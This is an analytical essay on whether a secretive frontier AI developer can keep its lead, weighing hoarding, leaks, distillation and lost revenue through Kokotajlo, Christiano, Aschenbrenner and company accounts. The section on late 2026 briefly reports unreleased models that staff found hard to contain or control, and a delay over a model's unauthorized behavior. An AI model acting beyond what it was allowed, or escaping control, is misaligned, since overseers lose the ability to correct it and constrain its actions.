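# Can a Secretive Frontier AI Developer Keep Its Lead?

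## What a developer can keep secret, and what a lead is

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A developer builds a model by running a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model answers well. It usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface.

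When a developer's researchers find a way to improve its models, the developer has to decide how much to share. Selling the improved model earns money, and publishing the method builds reputation and attracts recruits, but both give rivals something to copy. Withholding means keeping an advance from outsiders, whether that is the result, the method, the trained model or access to it. People disagree about whether a developer that withholds stays ahead for longer or falls back sooner.

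The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described an early version of the problem in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He pictured a period of very fast progress in which the leading AI companies "go quiet", continuing to learn from everyone else's published research but keeping their own secret. He thought one of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, meaning enough of an advantage in technology and other resources to dominate the world if it chose to. The company might never use that advantage, out of caution or scruple, or might try and fail.

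### What can be withheld

There are several stopping points between full publication and full secrecy. Roughly from least to most secret, a developer can keep back:

1. The method. Customers can use the model, but the developer does not publish the training data, the algorithms or the record of what it tried without success.
2. The weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it without paying. Some developers publish their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those of their strongest models.
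3. The written-out reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text, a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced a model, o1, whose users saw only a summary of that text.
4. Access for some customers. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.
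5. All outside access. Only the developer's own staff use the model.
6. The fact that the advance exists.

While a developer sells access to a model, rivals can collect its answers and use them to train their own weaker models, which is called distillation. Answers alone are enough for this, though the model's written-out reasoning is more useful for training. The developer can stop distillation by closing off outside access.

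Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, and some of it is routine. Acharya and Delaney (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each tested and refined their models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Google's engineers also had a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that Google did not sell.

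Hiding that an advance exists goes further than hiding how it works, because rivals benefit from knowing that something works. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it did not describe the training algorithm. But it did disclose that reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward, had taught the model to reason better, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. Rivals could learn from this which line of research to pursue. Similarly, in 2025 the public knew that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal skills in competition mathematics months before OpenAI planned to let outsiders use it.

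### Time and distance

"Lead" has two meanings, and the two can easily diverge. The time lead is how long the nearest rival will need to do what the leader can do today. The capability gap is how much more the leader can do than the rival at the same moment, or how many more useful ideas it holds.

Suppose a leader and a rival each double their stock of useful ideas every year, and the rival is one year behind. Today the leader has 200 ideas and the rival has 100. In three years the leader will have 1,600 and the rival 800. The capability gap will have grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the time lead will still be one year, because the rival will need one more year to reach 1,600. More generally, if the leader's stock at time *t* is *A*(*t*) and the rival follows the same path *L* years later, the capability gap is *A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*). Whenever growth is speeding up, this gap widens even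 though *L* is constant.

Kokotajlo treated the two as the same in 2019 and later called this his big mistake. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, though the second car stays three seconds behind.

When the whole field speeds up, a fixed number of secret ideas gives a developer a shorter lead. A developer with 100 ideas that its rival lacks is two years ahead if the rival finds 50 a year, but only about ten weeks ahead if the rival finds 500 a year.

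Which measure of a lead matters depends on what one fears or hopes for. A company that wants to sell the best product for another season cares about time. For world domination, the gap may matter more. A reader suggested this to Kokotajlo, who had tied decisive advantage to clock time, and he replied that the gap might well be the better model.

Outsiders have trouble observing either a developer's secrets or its lead. They can compare when two companies released models of similar strength, but a company that withholds its best work looks less advanced than it is. If both companies withhold, the release dates may be very weak evidence of which one is ahead.

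### The account

Secrecy lengthens a lead if it slows rivals more than it slows the developer. Suppose a rival would catch up in six months if the developer sold and published as usual. If secrecy delays the rival by three months and slows the developer by one, the lead grows to roughly eight months. If the lost revenue slows the developer by four months instead, the lead falls to five months, which is shorter than it would have been without secrecy, even though nothing leaked.

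The rival's delay depends on how much it would have learned from an open developer and how much it learns from a secretive one anyway. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that other firms get from one firm's research without fully paying for it. In an analysis for NIST, the US standards institute, the economist Adam Jaffe described the kind of spillover that concerns AI developers most, in which one party creates knowledge and another uses it for nothing or for less than it is worth.

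The law gives the developer some help. Under the U.S. Code (2021), valuable information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and its value comes from other people not knowing it. But the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal criminal cases, excludes the skills and abilities that an employee develops on the job. This exclusion is important, at least for a business that depends on a few experts.

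The law also does not stop every accident or theft. Acharya and Delaney write that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Leaked knowledge helps a rival only if the rival can use it. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognize, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, from basic skills and a shared language to the latest results in the field. If they are right, the same leak could save one rival months and be nearly useless to another that knows less.

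A developer that hides its lead loses sales, and with them money for chips and staff. Kokotajlo's review lists two other advantages of a visible leader that a hidden one might forgo: it attracts talent and investment more easily, and its users supply it with data. But serving customers ties up computers that could be running experiments, so a developer that withdraws a model from sale may speed up its own research, at least until the money runs short.

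Many of the advantages and disadvantages of secrecy are hard to quantify, so informed people reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps a developer keep its lead. Some expect a secretive developer's advances to build on one another until rivals cannot catch up. Others expect it to lose the lead to developers that keep selling, because it gives up revenue. A middle position is that a developer does best by selling access to its models while hiding how it made them.

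### How things stand in late 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Staff were arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones altogether. One idea was to keep the strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

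These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but public results are consistent with their claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems.

Still, the gap between a company's internal and public models doesn't measure its lead, because its rivals have internal models too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With leads this short, gaining or losing a few months through secrecy could change who is ahead.

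Most of the people in Mills's article were worried about safety and described the new models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Safety was also OpenAI's stated reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

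The competitive motive is simpler. Acharya and Delaney ask why a company would give competitors the same tools that could accelerate its own research, and they expect the temptation to withhold them to grow as models get better at that research. In practice, the motives are mixed. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, it cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to monitor that reasoning without first having to make it presentable.

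A developer's motive for withholding a model makes no difference to rivals, who cannot distill a model they cannot query. But it does affect how the developer uses the model internally. A company that withholds a model for competitive reasons wants its own researchers to use it as much as possible, while a company that fears losing control of the model has reason to restrict them too. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Restricting everyone's access slows the developer as well as its rivals, so if the developer loses ground as a result, that is weak evidence about whether secrecy helps a company keep its lead.

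### What researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether organizations would deploy a model that could significantly speed up AI research or keep it internal.

The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found candidates through conference workshops, referrals, and searches for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They deliberately included skeptics, but people who agree to an hour's conversation on this subject have probably thought about it more than their colleagues, and may take it more seriously. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, and four others had previously.

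Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such a model internal, four expected public release, and six said something in between, for instance that it would vary by company. "Internal" generally meant closed to the public and paying customers, but not necessarily to government agencies. On a broader count, 17 of all 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

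The reasons participants gave are more informative than their vote. Preserving a competitive advantage came up in 12 transcripts, and scarce computing power in 10. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries, which would make renting it out to customers a poor use of it. Another expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and distill it into cheaper models for sale. That would bring in some revenue while denying rivals access to the original.

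Financial pressure, the main argument for public release, also came up in 10 transcripts. A startup founder thought people overrated the chances of secrecy, because the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue grow. In seven transcripts, participants suggested that governments might step in to stop a company from keeping such a system to itself. In four, participants argued that AI companies know too little about other industries to exploit their models alone, and so have a lot to gain from trade. In three, participants doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it tried, because staff change jobs, spies get in, and other people make the same discoveries independently.

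## The case that withholding advances lengthens a lead

In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo argued that to dominate, an AI project only has to know more than any other single project, which it can do by keeping its discoveries to itself. He was answering people who thought that no project could pull far ahead of the others. They expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many companies and countries that trade with one another and copy one another's technology. They thought a project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined to dominate, which seemed very unlikely. Kokotajlo accepted the comparison, along with a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the change would be 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

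### How a hoarder gets ahead

In Kokotajlo's model, several projects make discoveries and either publish or hoard each one. A project can use everything published, plus its own hoard. Every project has the same public ideas, so the one with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with.

Suppose that 1,000 ideas are public. The leader has kept 60 more secret, and ten rivals have each kept 40 more secret. No two developers have the same secret ideas. Together the rivals know 1,400 ideas, and the leader knows 1,060. But the rivals also hide their ideas from one another, so each can use only 1,040. The leader is therefore ahead of every rival, even though the rivals together have discovered far more.

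If the leader also makes discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, its lead grows every month. Kokotajlo added that ideas help a project find further ideas, and he expected this feedback to widen the lead much faster.

The model assumes that a developer gets nothing in return for publishing. It can read its rivals' papers whether or not it publishes its own, so it loses nothing by withholding advances. Its lead then depends on whether those advances stay secret and whether it can afford to keep withholding them.

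### Leaks, money and coalitions

Kokotajlo thought withheld ideas would get out through leaks, spying, and products that rivals can copy. He argued that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and on institutions such as companies and governments, which would work much as they do now. If research runs ten times faster and secrets get out only a little faster, a project can get much further ahead before its rivals learn how it did so. He was not especially confident about this, and thought AI might make spying either easier or harder.

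Kokotajlo's claim is more convincing for secrets that leak through gossip and departing staff than for wholesale theft. Suppose rivals learn two of the leader's secret discoveries each month. If the leader makes 10 discoveries a month, rivals learn a fifth of them, but if it makes 100, they learn only 2 percent. A spy who copies the leader's entire code base, or the weights of its best model, gets everything up to that day, however fast the leader has been working. If a year of research now produces as much as ten years did before, one such theft a year does more damage.

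Weights and ideas also need different protection. Analysts at RAND, a policy research organization, point out that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. For the same reason, AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a project Kokotajlo helped write, gives a company separate ratings for how well it protects its weights and its research secrets.

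Kokotajlo's historical example was the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of that spying, broadly supports him. It concludes that the Soviet Union could have built nuclear weapons within a few years without spies, and that spying most likely made it slightly faster, though even a slight gain may have mattered strategically. However, the bomb is a better guide to the theft of methods than to the theft of weights. Building a bomb also required uranium, plutonium and huge industrial plants, which spies could not supply, while a thief who steals a model's weights needs only enough computers to run them.

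Kokotajlo argued that a leading project might survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He pointed to DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. He saw no reason why the pressure to earn money quickly should rise 10 or 100 times along with the pace of research. Christiano objected that projects that sold their technology could outspend one that relied on such funding.

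Kokotajlo expected an AI project to keep its secrets better than England did during the Industrial Revolution, because one company leaks less than an entire economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. England, he recalled, passed laws to keep its early industrial technology inside the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

He also considered whether rivals could unite against a hoarder by sharing research with one another and shutting the leader out. He argued that a research alliance would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful alliance would in effect be one more project, so a single project could still end up dominant.

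The reply about talent is weaker if progress depends mainly on computing power, which rivals can pool by contract. The reply about alliances supports Kokotajlo's conclusion that *some* project might dominate, but if that project is an alliance of rivals that overtakes the original hoarder, secrecy has failed to protect the hoarder's lead. Still, the alliance would have to hide its own discoveries from the leader, which gets harder as it includes more people who could leak them.

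Kokotajlo expected secrecy to be imperfect. In his scenario, the leader starts one year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months. He thought this might still be enough, because by then a six-month lead would equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. By his own multipliers, the figure should be 5 to 50 years.

### The mistake

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the central step of this argument. He had inferred that because the capability gap grows in the hoarding model, the time lead also grows, or at least doesn't shrink.

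Take first a world in which every project hoards everything. Each project's stock of ideas, *A*, grows in proportion to its size, at the same rate *g* for all of them. The follower matches the leader's present stock after a time *τ*, where

*A*(follower) × e^(*gτ*) = *A*(leader), so *τ* = ln[*A*(leader) / *A*(follower)] / *g*.

As in the case of the two cars on the ramp, both stocks grow by the same percentage each month, so the ratio between them and the time lead, *τ*, stay constant. The gap between the stocks grows by that same percentage. Even with perfect secrecy on all sides, the leader only keeps the time lead it started with.

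In practice, projects also learn from published research. Kokotajlo supposed that the leading project makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. He compared public research to a strong wind that pushes two racing cars equally. The leading car still pulls slightly further ahead, but the wind carries the second car across the gap in less and less time.

If the gap is *G* ideas and the follower gains *v* ideas a month, the time lead is roughly *G*/*v*. A gap of 120 ideas is a 12-month lead when the follower gains 10 ideas a month. If research speeds up and the follower gains 100 a month, the same gap is a 1.2-month lead. To stay 12 months ahead, the leader would then need a gap of 1,200 ideas.

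A leader would have trouble building a lead when most new ideas are public. Suppose that, at the faster pace, 90 new ideas a month are public, the follower finds 10 of its own, and the leader finds 12. The leader is 20 percent better at private research, yet the gap grows by only two ideas a month. At that rate, the leader would need 45 years to add the missing 1,080 ideas to its lead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of rapid AI progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

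The time lead stays constant only if the capability gap grows by the same percentage as the follower's pace. This happens automatically when every developer withholds its advances and grows at the same rate, but not when most of the acceleration comes from public research.

Kokotajlo had thought that the front-runner's lead was, if anything, more likely to lengthen than to shorten. After the correction, he saw a strong force that automatically works to shorten it, and he told a reader that the argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion."

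Even with the correction, hoarding can still benefit the leader. If the leader in the example had published everything, the follower would have had all of its ideas and the lead would have been close to zero. Secrecy can keep a lead longer than it would be under openness, even if the lead shrinks every year.

### What a large share of the research would buy

Kokotajlo allowed for an exception in which progress might be concentrated, with one corporation doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research. He thought that this share, at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

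He didn't derive the figure, but his corrected model gives the lead that would result from it. Suppose the leader makes 30 percent of all discoveries and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes. Eventually the follower has 70 ideas for every 100 the leader has. If the stock of ideas doubles every year, the follower needs about six months to get from 70 to 100, so the leader is about six months ahead. In general, if the leader makes a share *s* of all discoveries and ideas double every *D* months, its lead settles at *D* × log₂[1/(1 − *s*)] months.

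| Leader's share of all discoveries | Time lead if ideas double every year | Time lead if ideas double every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 30 percent | 6.2 months | 1.5 months |
| 50 percent | 12 months | 3 months |

A lead that starts out larger than these figures shrinks toward them, and one that starts at zero grows to them. So a leader with 30 percent of the research gains much more from secrecy than one with 10 percent, but most of that gain, measured in time, disappears if the whole field speeds up fourfold.

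These figures favor the leader because they leave out leaks and independent rediscovery of its secrets. If the follower promptly learns half of what the leader hides, a 30 percent share of discoveries has the same effect as a 15 percent share, and the six-month lead falls to less than three. If the follower makes 20 percent of all discoveries and also stops publishing them, the leader has 80 ideas for every 70 of the follower's, and the lead falls to just over two months. This matters because the strongest rivals of today's frontier developers also have secrets.

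In his review, Kokotajlo also stood by his claim about leaks. A reader argued there that spying and leaking are largely social activities, which may not speed up along with technology, so hoarding gets easier as research accelerates. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor, but was unsure whether it could outweigh the automatic shrinking. In the simple model above, it cannot do so alone, because a leader whose secrets never leak reaches at most the figures in the table. To exceed them, the leader would need another advantage, such as a growing share of all research. It could also try to hold back its rivals. Kokotajlo noted that big companies with a technical lead often do this, for instance by lobbying for regulation that keeps competitors out.

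The model makes the simplifying assumption that all ideas are equally useful. Another reader suggested that a project might gain an overwhelming advantage in one important capability while only matching its rivals in the rest. Kokotajlo thought that sudden advances in different areas would probably go to different rivals and average out, at least if taking over the world requires many capabilities at once, though he was unsure of this too. If a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, a developer that hides the right one could delay its rivals for longer than one would estimate by counting ideas.

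### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged American AI companies to protect their research from the Chinese government for their country's sake. He wanted them to guard their model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer get a better model from the same computing power. He did not ask them to stop selling access to their models.

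Aschenbrenner thought it was more urgent to protect AI companies' methods than their models' weights. In his view, stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would not help China much without the recipe for building it. But he believed companies were already working out the methods behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. He thought that if they waited until AGI arrived to secure those methods, they would be too late.

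Aschenbrenner measured the value of the secrets in computing power. He estimated that better algorithms made the same computing power go about three times as far each year. RAND's analysts similarly report that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Aschenbrenner expected the secrets that American companies would accumulate before AGI to be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By comparison, he guessed that US restrictions on chip exports raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

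At a threefold gain each year, a 10- to 100-fold advantage equals about two to four years of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo's correction applies here too. If the annual gain rose to tenfold, a rival could make up that advantage in one to two years.

Aschenbrenner thought that companies could keep such secrets if they tried. Perhaps only a few dozen people would need the details of a given breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give away some of their strategies in an hour's conversation. But he thought companies would need government help to keep secrets from a determined foreign state. That help would come with security clearances, isolated data centers and limits on employees' freedom to leave.

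Aschenbrenner acknowledged that all this would slow research, but he argued that it was better for the United States to work at 90 percent speed and keep its secrets than to work at full speed and have China steal everything. However, a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone may fall behind American competitors that don't. Aschenbrenner described this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each company's interest conflicts with the interest they share. His argument therefore supports common rules for all American developers more than it supports secrecy by any one of them.

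Aschenbrenner also gave an example of a single secret that mattered. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him, against his instincts, not to publish. In Germany the physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and ruled graphite out. Without Fermi's result to correct them, the Germans pursued heavy water instead, and Aschenbrenner held that this doomed their project. It was probably not the only reason the project failed, since Germany put far fewer resources into a bomb than America did. But the case shows that withholding one result can set a rival back by far more than the time it would take to repeat the measurement, if the rival has already made a mistake and doesn't know it.

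### Which of his predictions can be checked

Aschenbrenner predicted that, unless security improved, American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted this warning in June 2024, so the period ended in June 2026. No public evidence shows such a leak, but that is weak evidence against one, because successful spies try not to be noticed. Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, said that security experts at major AI companies had told him China had probably already penetrated those companies. This is an informed suspicion that doesn't identify anything China took.

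The best-documented theft is one that Aschenbrenner cited. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was starting an AI company in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The case shows that one employee could take a great deal from a company with relatively good security. But it cannot confirm Aschenbrenner's prediction, because the theft came before his essay. The files also described Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, whereas Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of training methods.

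He also predicted that freely available models would fall well behind as leading companies stopped publishing. A two-year scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades this as his one clear miss, because the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the frontier. Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) also finds that he failed to foresee how well such models would do. Both evaluations relied heavily on the AI model Claude for research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analysts would be. Estimates of the gap also vary. Axios's *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that it had largely disappeared. Aschenbrenner expected well-kept secrets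 to produce a lead of years, far longer than any of these estimates.

But he had expected that lead only if the secrets were safe. A short lead could mean that China stole them, as he feared, or that Chinese researchers didn't need them. The scorecard suggests that independent work is part of the explanation, citing the research group Epoch AI, which regards some of the Chinese company DeepSeek's changes to model design as real innovations. Perfect security at American companies would not have prevented those changes.

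The evidence of copying through products is much better. In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI. One of the companies, Moonshot AI, allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. This took millions of queries, but no access to weights or research notes. The defenses Aschenbrenner proposed would have done little to stop this, because the companies were collecting outputs that the American developers were selling.

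## The case that lost revenue costs a secretive developer its lead

A developer that stops selling its models keeps rivals from distilling them, but gives up the income that would have paid for better ones. Paul Christiano raised this objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 post. He expected a project that refused to sell to have less money than its competitors, and so fall further and further behind them in computing power.

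### Why sellers might pull ahead

Christiano argued that companies let others use their technology because customers pay for it, and the companies spend that money on developing more. A project that forgoes this revenue will soon own less technology than an ordinary competitor that started level with it. He allowed that leaks, spying and imperfect markets can make selling less attractive, but he thought protection from spies was not usually worth the cost of not trading.

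He also questioned the hoarding model's assumption that every project can use other people's ideas for free. Many companies keep their technology private and charge for its use. A hoarder would have to pay them too, and it would need something to sell to raise the money.

In today's AI industry, money matters more for getting hardware than for getting ideas, because a developer can read a rival's paper for free but somebody has to pay for the chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes a supply chain in which companies such as Nvidia design the chips, TSMC and Samsung make them, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour. OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centers and rent most of their computing from cloud companies.

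Christiano thought that withholding AI from the market would become more expensive as the technology improved. The ambitious AI projects of 2019 lost little by not selling, because they had made little of value. He expected that once projects had something valuable, those that traded would advance far faster than those that used their inventions only in-house.

He added that a project with a large enough technical advantage could become dominant by selling products and would not need secrecy. Kokotajlo doubted this because he thought that a company growing so powerful through sales would attract attention, and that others would nationalize, tax or copy it first.

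### Hanson on self-sufficiency

The economist Robin Hanson had made a broader argument for exchange twenty years earlier, in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). Autarky means self-sufficiency, and the dreams are visions of a future in which some small part of the world hardly depends on the rest. Hanson's examples included space colonies, human-level AI and a "local singularity", a burst of progress confined to one place. Small tribes once made almost everything they needed, but modern people are rich because they divide their labor across the world, and Hanson did not expect them to give that up for a long time.

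Yudkowsky and Hanson (2008) brought this disagreement to AI in a debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thought a single machine might improve itself until it could overpower everyone. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to others, and why that AI would go to war instead of trading on them. He gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

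Hanson based his estimate on past patterns of innovation and growth, which might not hold for machines that do research. He was also addressing a more extreme question than whether a large company can stay six months ahead. A developer that withholds its models is far from self-sufficient, since it still buys chips, electricity and skilled labor from the rest of the world. Hanson's argument counts against such a developer only if it cannot pay for these inputs without selling its models.

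Exchange also does not guarantee that power stays spread out. One reader of the debate suggested that if an AI's rate of innovation grows more than proportionally with its size, the largest AI could stay ahead even if it traded away everything it invented. Exchange also appeals less to competitors who expect the winner to take everything. A list of factors that Yudkowsky and Hanson compiled includes the observation that competitors share more information when they expect smooth payoffs than when each hopes to reach "the Holy Grail" first.

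### Kokotajlo's replies and his concession

Kokotajlo accepted that sellers would win in the long run, but he thought a leading project might need only a few years, and that it could survive that long on outside money. In his view, companies with astonishing technology, perhaps a few years from human-level AI, should have no trouble raising money. He noted that companies sometimes hoard technology even in very competitive industries, and that militaries do so routinely.

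Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought this underestimated how much money a hoarder would need. He reasoned that if AI research made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, at least a tenth of all economic output would probably go into that research. He argued that even Google could not invest on that scale without making some short-term profit.

Dai and Christiano persuaded Kokotajlo on this point. He conceded that in a boom, the people who can afford an ambitious project one year will be "paupers by comparison" with those who can afford one the next. A project that hoards its insights might still have more of them than anyone else, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the funding.

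AI's share of world output is far below a tenth, but spending has already risen fast enough to illustrate the problem. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A backer who in 2023 had set aside enough for that whole year's computing could have paid for about four days of that quarter.

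The concession may go a little too far, however. Investors who hold shares in chipmakers, cloud companies or rival AI developers, rather than cash, get richer in the same boom and could keep financing a hoarder out of their gains. The hoarder's main difficulty is persuading them to do so when companies with growing sales are seeking the same money.

Kokotajlo also suggested that AI might speed up AI research before it did much for the wider economy, in which case a secretive developer's backers would not fall behind so quickly. Dai replied that this would happen only if progress depended more on insights than on computing power, and if leading projects were farsighted enough to forgo short-term profits. He was unsure about the first condition and did not believe the second would hold.

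Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax the whole AI economy and give the proceeds to one secret project. Suppose ten equal companies each use half of their computing for research. The government takes a tenth of each company's computing and gives it to the project, which uses all of it for research. The project then has as much computing as one company had before the tax, while each company has 45 percent of that amount left for research. The project therefore does more than twice as much research as any of them, and it keeps this advantage as they grow because its funding grows with their sales.

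This is Kokotajlo's best answer to Christiano, who agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but disagreed with him about private companies. Even so, a state can tax only companies within its reach, so the secret project could lose to a foreign developer that sells worldwide.

### What the companies' accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public, lets outsiders test Christiano's argument in some detail. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue had been $1.2 billion a year earlier. The operating loss was $693 million, according to The Register, as quoted in Tsai's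 *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Most of the $80.7 billion net loss was a non-cash accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation.

So sales paid for nearly all of Anthropic's spending in those six months. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noting that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Christiano's cycle, in which sales pay for more research, was working for at least one frontier developer.

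Anthropic gave up little research to achieve this. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development used most of the first-half computing, and that serving customers used an estimated less than a third. Serving customers therefore took under $3 billion of computing and brought in more than $16 billion in revenue, or more than five dollars for every dollar spent. If Anthropic had stopped selling, it could have increased its research computing by about half at most, and it would have lost the income that paid for all of it.

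One of Field and colleagues' interviewees suggested that computing might be worth ten times its cost in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a dollar of computing is worth ten dollars inside the company but, on the figures above, earns only about five from customers. The company can spend those five dollars on more computing, though, and each of them is then worth ten inside the company. Keeping the computing for research therefore makes sense only if the company cannot turn its revenue into more computing soon enough.

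Chips and data centers take time to build, which limits how quickly a developer can add computing. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion and its computing bill reached $9.9 billion, with the bill rising from 48 to 58 percent of revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that the company bought $5 billion of that computing under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Anthropic could therefore still buy computing at short notice, but it got less for each dollar.

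OpenAI relied much more on investors. Reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, so customers covered less than 40 percent of its costs. In March 2026 the company raised another $122 billion. So Kokotajlo was right that investors will cover very large losses at a leading AI company.

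But they did so for a company whose sales they expected to grow. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that by spring 2026 OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users, and that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster. Microsoft, an early backer, also wanted more than future profits. For the $13 billion it invested between 2019 and 2023, it got a claim on about half of those profits and built OpenAI's models into its own products. A developer that withheld its models could not have offered Microsoft models to use in its products.

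Josh You estimates that Anthropic's computing budget has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic also covers more of its costs from sales, so its faster growth is what Christiano would have predicted. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares just two companies and Anthropic started from a smaller base.

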